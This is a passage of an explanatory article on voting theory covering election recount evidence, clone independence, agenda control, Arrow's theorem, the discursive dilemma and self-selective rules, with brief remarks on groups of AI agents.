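Incomplete ballots also bring the rules closer together. If every voter named only one candidate, instant runoff, Borda and head-to-head votes would all elect the plurality winner, because there would be nothing else to count. In real elections, many voters rank only some of the candidates. In 95 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, so many ballots named neither finalist that the winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast. Some cities make this worse by limiting how many candidates a voter may rank. In a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the winner finished with 24.3% of all ballots cast.

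*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) found the same effect in simulations based on a large US survey. Earlier work with that survey had concluded that Condorcet methods elect more moderate candidates than instant runoff does. When the simulated voters left some candidates unranked, as real voters do, the difference nearly disappeared.

Recounts probably understate how much the rules would disagree if ballots recorded voters' full opinions. A voter who ranks only Palin may well have a view about Begich and Peltola, but no recount can recover it.

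Finally, candidates and voters adapt to the voting rule. Under plurality, a candidate who expects to split a party's vote may not run, and supporters of a weak candidate may vote for a stronger one (discussed further in the section on misreporting). So recounting instant-runoff ballots under plurality shows who would win with those ballots, but a real plurality election would have produced different ones. Nearly all the ranked ballots in these studies come from places that already use instant runoff or its multi-seat version, so the evidence about other rules is weaker.

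How quickly people adapt is less clear. Palin's voters had good reason to switch to Begich in November 2022, since they had just seen Palin lose to Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune found little sign that they did, and Palin again finished ahead of Begich, by about 5,000 first-place votes.

### Small groups and close contests

Most votes are held in clubs, offices and committees, where the evidence is much less reassuring. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. Only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner, compared with more than 99% of the US elections. Some of the rest may have been ties, which are common when few people vote. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Polls with more voters seem considerably more likely to have a Condorcet winner. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites a 2024 study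 by Andrew Myers, who runs the website, in which 83% of non-political polls with at least ten votes had one, as did 98.8% of those with at least 300.

Chance explains much of this. Suppose each voter independently has a 55% chance of preferring A to B. B still wins the head-to-head vote more than a quarter of the time with 33 voters, but almost never with 3,300. Nine options make 36 pairs, so in a small group the less favored option is likely to win a few of the comparisons, which can create a cycle. A club choosing a book or a logo may also have no equivalent of the left-right line.

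Large electorates have the same problem when the contest is close. In the 2021 election for a Minneapolis council seat, the head-to-head results formed a cycle. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by fewer than 20. A 2022 race for Oakland's school board also had a cycle, and its smallest margin was fewer than 50 votes. The county first announced the wrong winner because of an error in its instant-runoff count. On the Oakland ballots, four of the five Borda versions that Fox and Bruyns tried elect Nick Resnick, and the fifth elects Mike Hutchinson, the actual winner, so even the choice of how to score blank rankings can change the Borda result.

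In a close race, different rules can choose different winners even when there is no cycle. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York, Donovan Richards led Elizabeth Crowley by 192 first-place votes out of about 195,000 ballots. Richards won the instant runoff and was the Condorcet winner, but all five versions of Borda would have elected Crowley.

In a public election with a clear favourite, most reasonable rules will elect the same person. The rule is likely to matter far more often when a committee of ten chooses among six options, so the committee has good reason to agree on a rule before anyone sees the ballots.

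## What happens when options are added, removed or voted on in a different order?

Even when a committee agrees on its voting rule in advance, the winner can depend on which options are on the ballot and the order in which the committee votes on them.

### When a losing option drops out

Saari imagined a department choosing whom to hire from four candidates. Its 30 members rank them like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
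|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | C | D | B |
| 6 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |
| 5 | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | D | A |
| 5 | C | D | B | A |
| 2 | D | B | C | A |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

Plurality puts A first with 9 votes, followed by B with 8, C with 7 and D with 6. Before the department can call A, C accepts a job elsewhere. Five of C's seven supporters rank D next and the other two rank B next, so without C, A falls from first to last even though nobody has changed their mind: D has 11 votes, B has 10 and A has 9. Hardly anyone would hold a new vote because the third-placed candidate had withdrawn.

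If any one candidate withdraws, the order of the remaining three reverses. D is the Condorcet winner, beating A 21–9, B 20–10 and C 17–13. A loses to each of the others 21–9, and led only because the other 21 voters split their first places among B, C and D.

Instant runoff has the same problem on these ballots. With all four candidates, it eliminates D first and A second, and C then beats B 20–10. If A, who loses anyway, withdraws before the vote, the rule eliminates B first and D then beats C 17–13. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would choose D in both cases, because D beats each remaining candidate head-to-head. Under such a rule, a loser's withdrawal can change the winner only if there was no Condorcet winner before the withdrawal.

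Saari proved that plurality allows every possible inconsistency of this kind. For example, four candidates form eleven groups of two or more. Whatever ranking is chosen for each group, some set of ballots makes plurality produce all eleven rankings. The Borda count can also be inconsistent, but every other points scheme allows all the combinations of rankings that Borda allows, plus some that it doesn't.

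That theorem doesn't show how often withdrawals matter. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measured this in 1,070 Scottish council elections, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate and treating each election as a contest for one seat. Under plurality, the winner could have changed in 32% of the elections if one losing candidate had withdrawn. The figure was 16% for Borda, 7% for instant runoff and 2% for ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head victories from the largest to the smallest, skips any that would complete a cycle, and elects the option with no accepted victory against it.

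### Adding a copy

Clones are options so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Under plurality, they take votes from each other. If 60 voters prefer both A and A′ to B but split 30–30 between them, B wins with the other 40 votes, although B would lose 60–40 to either A or A′ alone. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the economist Nicolaus Tideman remembers winning a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

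Under Borda, adding a similar option can help the original win. Suppose 55 voters prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A. Someone then adds B′, which every voter ranks directly below B, so 55 voters rank the options A-B-B′ and 45 rank them B-B′-A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 55 × 2 = 110 points, while B gets 55 + 45 × 2 = 145 and wins. With nine such copies, B could win with the support of just over one voter in eleven.

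This works because everyone agrees that the copy, B′, is slightly worse than B. If 50 of the 100 voters preferred B′ to B, B and B′ would each score 95 and A would still win with 110. Someone trying to exploit the Borda count would therefore do better to add inferior versions of their favourite option than equally good ones.

In 1987, Tideman proposed a criterion called independence of clones to rule out both effects. A rule meets it if removing one clone from the ballot never changes whether the winner comes from that group of clones, or whether any particular option outside the group wins. Instant runoff meets this criterion. When it eliminates A′, those 30 ballots move to A, who then beats B 60–40.

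*Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that instant runoff was the only well-known rule that passed among those Tideman checked. Instant runoff doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, so he devised ranked pairs to pass and also elect that winner. His first version failed in some cases involving ties, and he and Thomas Zavist fixed it two years later. The Schulze method also passes, as does Split Cycle, a newer rule that discards the narrowest victory in every cycle. Most other ranked rules fail, including the two-round runoff. If 60 voters divide equally among four clones, each clone gets 15 votes, and two opponents with 20 each take both places in the second round. Approval voting doesn't use rankings, so the definition doesn't apply directly, but voters who like two similar options can mark both.

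### What independence of clones leaves open

The criterion protects a group of clones but does not ensure that the best of them wins. In a twelve-voter example from Berker and colleagues, instant runoff elects one clone even though nine voters prefer the other. The preferred clone is eliminated in the first round because it has the fewest first-place votes.

Tideman's test also doesn't cover options that are merely similar. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Palin and Begich were both Republicans, but they weren't clones, because many of Begich's voters ranked Peltola second. Instant runoff could therefore pass the test even though Begich would have won the seat if Palin hadn't run. In the Scottish elections, parties often ran several candidates, but Delemazure found no perfect clones. Clones are more common when a few people rank similar texts. In each of 2,581 votes, five people ranked four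 statements written by a language model, and at least two of the statements were clones in 36.5% of those votes.

No rule that picks the majority winner between two options can extend the guarantee to near-clones. Suppose 50 voters rank A-B-C, 50 rank C-B-A and one ranks A-C-B. A and B are near-clones because they are next to each other on 100 of the 101 ballots. A beats each rival 51–50, but if A withdraws, C beats B 51–50, so A's near-clone doesn't win in its place.

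The rules that pass Tideman's test still do better in practice. Delemazure studied pairs of Scottish candidates who were ranked next to each other on at least 80% of ballots. Removing one of the pair had no undue effect on the result in 94% of cases under instant runoff and ranked pairs, compared with 84% under plurality and Borda.

In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) proposed a criterion that also covers options that aren't clones. If A would win without B, and a majority prefers A to B, then adding B should not make a third option win. The Split Cycle rule meets this criterion, but instant runoff does not, as Begich's defeat shows.

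They chose not to ban every case in which a losing option changes the winner. Suppose A beats C by one vote, B beats A by three and C beats B by five. Without B, A should win. With B on the ballot, every option loses to another, but C loses by the least, so C seems the better choice. Adding B changes the winner from A to C because a majority prefers B to A. The next section discusses the stricter demand that other options should never matter.

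### Voting in a different order

Many groups vote on two options at a time, and the winner meets the next option on the list. Legislatures call this the amendment procedure. The 39 ballots from the American Mathematical Society's example (13 A-B-C, 14 B-C-A and 12 C-A-B) show how much the order can matter:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B 25–14 | C beats A 26–13 | C |
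| B beats C 27–12 | A beats B 25–14 | A |
| C beats A 26–13 | B beats C 27–12 | B |

In a cycle of three options, the one that enters the voting last always wins, because it loses to only one other option and the first vote removes that rival.

Voters who look ahead can change this pattern. If the first vote is between A and B, they know that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C. They are in effect choosing between B and C, so B wins 27–12, with the A-B-C voters voting for B even though they prefer A. The other two orders elect C and A, so a chair who knows how people will vote can still get any of the three options by choosing the order.

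If voters are honest, a Condorcet winner wins under the amendment procedure whatever the order, because it wins every vote once it enters. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists the British Parliament and the US Congress among the bodies that use this procedure. Germany, France, Spain and many other European countries use the successive procedure, which considers one option at a time and adopts it if a majority prefers it to all the remaining options.

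Under the successive procedure, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to win only if it is voted on last or second to last. In Saari's eleven-member department, C is the Condorcet winner, but only four members rank it first. If the chair puts C to the vote first, C fails, and B then beats A 6–5.

Bredereck and colleagues tested both procedures on real voting data and found that changing the order could rarely make a chosen option win. This fits the evidence that most large electorates have a Condorcet winner. Small committees more often lack one.

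### When policies vary in several ways

Legislatures can adjust several things at once, which gives whoever sets the agenda far more to work with. Suppose three councillors are deciding how much to change spending on roads and parks, in millions. P wants no change, Q wants 10 more for roads, and R wants 10 more for parks. Each prefers whichever package is closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line. The current plan adds 3 to each budget, and the chair proposes four replacements in turn:

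| Roads, parks | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Distance from R | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | – |
| +6, +6 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Q and R |
| +6, −5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | P and Q |
| +14, +3 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 | Q and R |
| −13, +3 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 | P and R |

Every change passes 2–1, and all three councillors end up much further from what they want than when they started.

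The McKelvey–Schofield theorem shows that this is possible in almost any such setting. If policies vary in two or more dimensions and every policy loses to some other policy, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Richard McKelvey proved this in 1976 for voters who, like the councillors, judge policies by distance, and Norman Schofield proved another version in 1978. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences, showing that chains link almost any two policies.

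When policies differ along two dimensions, there is unlikely to be one that no other can beat. With an odd number of voters, a policy is unbeaten only if it lies on every line that leaves no more than half of the voters' ideal policies on either side. The three sides of the triangle joining the councillors' ideal policies are all such lines, but no single point lies on all three, so every policy can be beaten. When policies differ along only one dimension, the middle voter's favourite is unbeaten.

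When there is only one stable policy, a series of majority votes can lead to it from any starting point, even if it doesn't beat every other policy directly. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) proves this for an even number of voters, at least four, who judge policies by their distance from the one they like best.

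### How much power does the agenda setter have?

The theorem shows which chains of votes exist, but a chair may not be able to use them. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that to do so, the chair must know everyone's preferences, and voters must support even tiny improvements without looking ahead. Moving away from the centre can also take a very long agenda or large swings between proposals, like the jump from +14 to −13 for roads. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally vote on the status quo last, so the final proposal has to beat it. Under that rule, −13, +3 would fail, because the councillors would unanimously keep +3, +3.

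Voters who look ahead also limit what the chair can achieve. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and everything that beats A also beats B. The policies that no other policy covers form the uncovered set, which tends to lie near the centre of the voters' ideals. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that if the chair fixes the whole agenda in advance and voters look ahead, the result can't be a policy that the status quo covers. That rules out −13, +3, because any two councillors who prefer some package to +3, +3 must also prefer it to −13, +3.

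Other institutions produce stability by restricting what people may propose. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time. Two of the three councillors want no change to the roads budget and two want no change to the parks budget, so separate votes leave both budgets alone. Q and R both prefer +3, +3 to this outcome, but they can't propose it because each vote covers only one budget. The result is stable, but P gets exactly what P wanted because of how someone divided the question.

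Looking ahead also protects voters less than it seems to. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote, instead of fixing the agenda in advance. In the paper's example, the status quo is Z and there are three rounds. From best to worst, the chair ranks the options W-X-Y-Z, and the three voters rank them Z-W-X-Y, X-Y-Z-W and Y-Z-W-X.

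The chair proposes Y, then X, then W. Each proposal passes, so the group adopts W, although every voter prefers Z and foresees the result. Two of the three voters accept Y in the first round because they prefer W to X, and if Y were rejected, the chair could still get Y and then X passed in the remaining two rounds. The voters can't keep Z, because two of them would accept Y over Z in the last round.

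Ali and colleagues proved that such a chair always gets their favourite policy, given enough rounds, if every other policy has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. This condition almost always holds in the standard model with three or more policy dimensions. The result also requires that only the chair can make proposals and that everyone knows when the voting will end. Earlier work found that a chair has much less power if proposals can continue indefinitely.

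The person who drafts the options can influence even a single ranked vote, by splitting a rival's support under plurality or adding weaker versions of a favourite under Borda. As Berker and colleagues note, near-copies are especially easy to make when the options are drafts of a text, and AI agents may soon write many of those drafts. A rule that is independent of clones limits the effect of near-copies, but it doesn't help if the drafter leaves out the option that would have won. A group that wants to limit the drafter's power also needs to let other people add options.

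## Is there a rule without these faults?

Every rule described so far has at least one fault. Plurality can elect an option that loses to every rival, Borda's winner can change when somebody adds an inferior copy of an existing option, and head-to-head votes can end in a cycle. Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all such faults. Earlier writers had mostly examined particular rules, but Arrow wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and showed that no rule meets them all when there are three or more options.

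### Five conditions

Arrow studied rules that turn the voters' rankings into one ranking for the group, and he allowed ties in both. The standard modern version of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, has five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. | Head-to-head votes, used only on profiles where they produce a consistent ranking |
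| Ordering | The group ranking covers every pair and is transitive: if A is at least as high as B, and B as C, then A is at least as high as C. | Head-to-head votes on all profiles, as the 39-voter cycle showed |
| Pareto | If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B. | Alphabetical order, whatever the ballots |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B. | The Borda count |
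| No dictator | There is no voter whose strict preferences the group always follows. | Copying one particular voter's ranking |

Each rule in the last column meets the other four conditions, so any four of the five are compatible. Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five if there are at least three options. This excludes many rules even with three voters and three options. Each voter can rank the options in 13 ways, counting ties, which makes 2,197 profiles. A rule can assign any of 13 group rankings to each profile, so there are 13²¹⁹⁷ possible rules, a number with 2,448 digits.

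Most voting rules break the independence condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eight voters rank four options C-A-B-D, six rank them A-C-D-B and one ranks them B-A-C-D. C wins the Borda count with 37 points to A's 36. If the last voter changes their ranking to A-B-D-C, A wins 37–36. The last voter preferred A to C in both rankings, so no voter's preference between A and C has changed.

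This differs from the withdrawals in the previous section because all four options stay on the ballot. Arrow seems to have confused the two problems. He defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the polls close, arguing that opinions about the dead candidate shouldn't affect the choice among the survivors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the options change in that case, while the voters' preferences presumably stay the same. Arrow's condition instead compares different preferences over the same options.

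The Pareto condition looks harder to reject. Plurality violates it, though, when a group uses plurality to rank all the options. If everyone ranks them A-B-C, B and C tie with no votes, even though everyone prefers B to C. Unanimity also counts for less when it rests on contradictory beliefs. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off because each overestimates his own chance of winning.

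### How the conditions produce a dictator

The standard proof uses coalitions, which are sets of voters. A coalition is decisive for A over B if the group ranks A above B whenever every member of the coalition does, however everyone else ranks them. The Pareto condition makes the coalition of all voters decisive for every pair. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller coalitions are decisive, down to a single voter.

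The proof first shows that a coalition with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a coalition gets A ranked above B when all its members prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Suppose also that the members all prefer A to a third option, C, while the other voters order A and C however they like. Because of independence, opinions about B can't affect the group's order of A and C, so we can choose those opinions freely. Let the members rank A above B and B above C, and let everyone else rank B above both A and C.

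The group then ranks A above B, because the coalition gets its way on that pair. It ranks B above C, because everybody does. The group ranking must be transitive, so A is above C. This holds however the outsiders order A and C, which makes the coalition decisive for A over C. If the members instead rank C-A-B and everyone else puts A below both, the same kind of argument makes the coalition decisive for C over B. Repeating these two steps makes it decisive for every pair of options.

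The next step shows that any decisive coalition with two or more members contains a smaller one. Split it into two parts and give the voters the rankings of a majority cycle:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the coalition | A | B | C |
| The other part | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the group ranks B above C. There are two possibilities for A and C:

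- If the group ranks A above C, the A-B-C voters have got their way alone, because everyone else prefers C to A.
- If it doesn't, C is at least level with A. B is above C, so B is also above A, and the B-C-A voters have got their way alone, because everyone else prefers A to B.

Either way, one part of the coalition has prevailed on one pair against all the other voters, so by the first step it is decisive for every pair. We can split that part again in the same way until we reach a single voter who is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator.

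The proof uses every condition. Universal domain means the proof can use any set of ballots, and independence means a result for one set can be carried over to another. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) formalizes two of John Geanakoplos's published proofs of the theorem in a form that a computer can check.

### Does this make all rules equally bad?

The theorem shows that every voting rule breaks at least one condition on at least one profile, but not how often this happens or how much it matters. One rule can therefore still be better than another, though people sometimes take the theorem to mean otherwise. Neither plurality nor ranked pairs meets all of Arrow's conditions, for example, but in the Scottish council elections ranked pairs was far less sensitive than plurality to a loser's withdrawal. Arrow later remarked that most systems don't work badly all the time, and that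 he had only proved that all of them can work badly at times.

Counting broken conditions doesn't help in choosing a rule either, because the Borda count and a rule that always copies one member's ranking each break one of the five.

In 1982, the political scientist William Riker read the theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy, in which government carries out the will of the people, is impossible. His conclusion follows only if a democracy has to meet all five conditions. The economist Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings contain too little information for good group decisions. Each way to avoid the theorem's result gives up one of the conditions or asks voters for something other than a ranking.

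### When preferences lie on a line

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if some combinations of rankings can't occur. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, head-to-head votes always produce a transitive ranking. Head-to-head voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa Bear ranks the temperatures hot-warm-cold, Mama Bear cold-warm-hot and Baby Bear warm-hot-cold. Each bear likes the porridge less the further it is from their favourite temperature. Warm beats both hot and cold 2–1, and hot beats cold 2–1, so the group ranks them warm-hot-cold. Baby Bear is the median voter, with one bear's favourite on each side of its own, and Baby Bear's favourite wins.

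The cyclic ballots in Arrow's proof aren't single-peaked, however the three options are ordered along a line. Each option comes last on somebody's ballot, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last.

With an even number of voters, ties can still make the result intransitive. Suppose one voter ranks C-A-B and another ranks B-C-A. These preferences fit on a line running B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin's 1980 remedy is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking that also fits the line. If the phantom ranks C-B-A, so does the group. However, whoever chooses the phantom's ranking has some influence over the result.

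The larger drawback is that a group can't make its members' preferences fit a line, and the preferences over roads-and-parks budgets in the previous section didn't. Knowing something about the voters isn't always enough, either. If three people divide a pie and each cares only about their own slice, then whatever the division, two of them can outvote the third for one that gives them both more.

Discussion may help by getting people to see the options in terms of the same question, even if they still disagree about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Christian List and colleagues, who compared participants' preferences before and after deliberative opinion polls. The results fit this idea, but the evidence is limited.

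### Vetoes and lotteries

Another possibility is to require less of the group ranking. Arrow required both victories and ties to be transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must tie with C. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that dropping this requirement for ties doesn't help much, because the only rules that then meet the other conditions are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed set of voters prevails whenever they all agree, and each of them can block any strict group preference they oppose. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, two options tie whenever two people rank them in opposite orders.

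The group can do better with a lottery, in which it draws one ballot at random and adopts that ballot's ranking. The result is always transitive and respects unanimous preferences, and every voter has the same chance of deciding. The probability that A finishes above B is the share of voters who prefer A to B, so opinions about other options don't affect it.

But few groups would like the results. On Malkevitch's 55 ballots, A would win with probability 18/55, or about a third, although 37 voters rank it last. E, the Condorcet winner, would win only 11% of the time. Maximal lotteries, discussed in a later section, avoid this problem by electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

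### Ratings instead of rankings

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result if those measurements can't be compared between people.

If a group can compare different people's welfare, several rules meet all five conditions. The group can add up everyone's welfare under each option and choose the option with the highest total, which requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's loss. Or it can choose the option whose worst-off person does best, which requires comparing how well off different people are.

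Suppose three voters rate two options from 0 to 10:

| Voter | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |

X has the higher total. But if voter 1 is more cautious with numbers and gives X 2 points and Y 1, Y wins 9–8, even though voter 1 still rates X twice as high as Y. So the group needs some reason to think that one voter's ten points mean the same as another's.

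Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option on a familiar scale, such as school grades, and that the option with the highest median grade should win. An option's median depends only on its own grades, so the rule meets a version of independence. The rule is also less sensitive to extreme scores. For example, X has the higher median whether voter 1 gives 10 and 5 or 2 and 1. Voters still need to agree on what the grades mean, because a strict grader's B may be as favourable as a generous grader's A.

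In this example both methods choose X, although two of the three voters prefer Y. Ratings can therefore override a majority even when there are only two options, where May's theorem supports majority rule most strongly. Some people will see that as an advantage, since voter 1 cares much more than the other two, while others will object that it rewards voters for using big numbers.

Voters must also keep their standards fixed when the options change. If people always give 10 to the best option available and 0 to the worst, removing one option can change their ratings of the others, and independence fails in practice.

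Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on the decision. An official comparing health policies may have reasonable evidence of who gains or loses and by how much. In an election, the only evidence of how much voters care may be what they choose to write on their ballots.

### Living without independence

Nearly all familiar ranked voting rules violate independence. Gerry Mackie, a critic of Riker's argument, thinks the condition gets much of its appeal from the word "irrelevant". It seems right that a choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore in 2000 shouldn't depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But the condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Maskin similarly argues in defence of Borda that where voters rank a third option may be some evidence of how strongly they prefer one of the other two.

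The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence because, he argues, dropping it leads to "gross manipulability". In the 15-voter Borda example, the last voter's real favourite is B, but ranking A first and C last gets A elected instead of C. The next section covers such strategic votes and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that changing the rule can't entirely remove the temptation to vote this way.

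For a group that votes with ranked ballots, giving up independence still seems the least harmful option. The group can limit the harm by using a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, because a loser's withdrawal can then change the result only when there is no Condorcet winner. Small committees are more likely to have no Condorcet winner, but they would also find it hard to guarantee single-peaked preferences or comparable ratings.

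### When the answers have to fit together

Groups often vote on several questions whose answers are logically linked. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court with three judges. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q), and not otherwise:

| Judge | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
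| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgments are inconsistent, even though each judge's own judgments are consistent. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

With three premises, voting on each premise can even produce a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of the three employees rejects a different premise, so every premise passes 2–1. The vote on the premises therefore commits them to giving up the pay rise, although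 all three oppose doing so.

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority rule. They considered groups of two or more people who judge p, q, "p and q" and its negation. The group's judgments must be complete and consistent, and must include whatever follows from the others. The rule must also meet three conditions:

- It accepts every combination of individually rational judgments (universal domain).
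- It treats all voters equally (anonymity).
- It treats all propositions in the same way, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer (systematicity).

No rule can do all of this. In the judges' table, p, q and "not both" each have exactly two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the court to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. So is rejecting all three, because the court would then deny p and deny q but accept "p and q". For larger odd groups, the proof adds pairs of people in which one accepts both p and q and the other rejects both. In an even group, half can accept "p and q" while the other half reject it, so the group must accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither.

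The majority cycle has the same structure. If we replace the judges' propositions with "A is preferable to B", "B is preferable to C" and "A is preferable to C", the table describes three voters whose majority preferences form a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is a special case of later, more general theorems about linked judgments.

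### Ways out of the discursive dilemma

The usual solution gives up systematicity. A group can vote on the premises and deduce the rest, as long as its members agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit warn that they may not, because one person's premise can be another person's conclusion. Voting only on the conclusion avoids that dispute but leaves the group without an agreed reason for its decision.

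When there is a correct answer, the two procedures lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of the three judges independently gets each premise right 80% of the time. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right verdict about 80% of the time, while voting on the conclusion does so only 70% of the time. If just one premise is true, voting on the conclusion is slightly more accurate, with 93% of verdicts right compared with 91%. A court that especially wants to avoid wrongful findings of liability might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion.

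Groups can also settle questions in order and let earlier decisions bind later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, when it considers cutting other spending, its earlier votes may already have committed it to an answer. The order of the votes can determine the outcome, as it did in the amendment procedure.

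A supermajority requirement avoids contradictions by leaving some questions open. In the judges' case, the court would accept a proposition only if more than two thirds of the judges supported it. If p, q and "not both" each had that much support, fewer than a third of the judges would reject each one. At least one judge would then have to accept all three, which no consistent judge can do. But with three judges, more than two thirds means all three, so the court in the table would decide nothing.

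Distance-based rules choose the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with the members' own answers. On the judges' table this produces a three-way tie, because each judge's set of answers has four disagreements in total with those of the other two. The court could let a presiding judge break such ties, though this would weaken anonymity. As with single-peaked preferences, the problem disappears if the judges can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other.

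AI agents could face the same dilemma. Three agents reviewing a program might judge whether outsiders can reach a piece of code, whether that code is unsafe, and therefore whether an attack is possible. If an operator records the majority answer to each question, the report could contradict itself.

In an interview about groups of AI agents (Franklin and Rachman, 2026, *Q&A*), List said that a collective counts as an agent only if it represents its environment, has goals and can act on its environment to pursue them. That includes a suitably organized company but not a crowd moving through a public space. The judges' table suggests that a group of AI agents could fail to meet these conditions by giving contradictory answers, which would leave it without a usable representation of its environment.

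List regards companies and churches as earlier kinds of artificial agent, and thinks the law on them offers a template for AI, though not all of it will apply. For example, when no individual is responsible for a harm, a court can hold the company itself liable and take its assets. List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system but does not claim to have an answer.

### Who chooses the rule?

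Since every rule has some fault, a group might vote on which rule to use. But it would need a rule for that vote too, and could need another vote to choose that rule.

The regress would stop if a rule could win a vote held under its own procedure. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) calls such a rule self-selective. Voters who know everyone's preferences can work out which option each rule would elect, and then rank the rules by those results.

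Many familiar rules fail this test. In Saari's department of eleven, plurality elects A and Borda elects C. If the members vote on which of the two rules to use, the six who prefer C to A choose Borda, so plurality loses even if the group counts that vote by plurality. On Malkevitch's ballots, Borda elects D, while a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner elects E. If the group votes on which of these two rules to use, Borda loses 28–27, even if the group counts that vote by Borda.

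A Condorcet rule does no better when majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever option it elects, a majority prefers another, so a rival rule that elects that other option will win a vote between the two rules. The same is true of every rule that decides between two options by majority.

Koray proved more generally that, among rules that treat all options equally and elect any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships select themselves in every case. A dictator has no reason to replace a rule that always gives them what they want. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) similarly shows that a dictatorship survives every vote on whether to replace it, as does a rule that rejects every change regardless of the votes.

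Requiring a rule to survive every possible challenge is demanding, because the rivals can include rules designed to win on one particular set of ballots. The later paper *Self-selective social choice functions* weakens this requirement by letting a constitution exclude inefficient rules before the vote. The argument also assumes that voters know what each rule would do for them. A group that chooses its rule before it knows the options has to judge the rules on more general grounds.

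In practice, groups often reduce the question to two options. Alaska's voters, for example, have twice kept ranked ballots in yes-or-no votes decided by simple majority. With only two options, any standard voting rule would have given the same result, but someone still had to decide which alternative to put on the ballot.

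## Can voters gain by misreporting or by multiplying their votes, and can AI agents do it?

Under any voting rule, a voter can cast a strategic vote, which is a ballot that misstates the voter's preferences to get a better outcome. Some members of Saari's eleven-person department could gain by casting one, but others would get a worse outcome than if they had voted honestly.

### Strategic votes in the department

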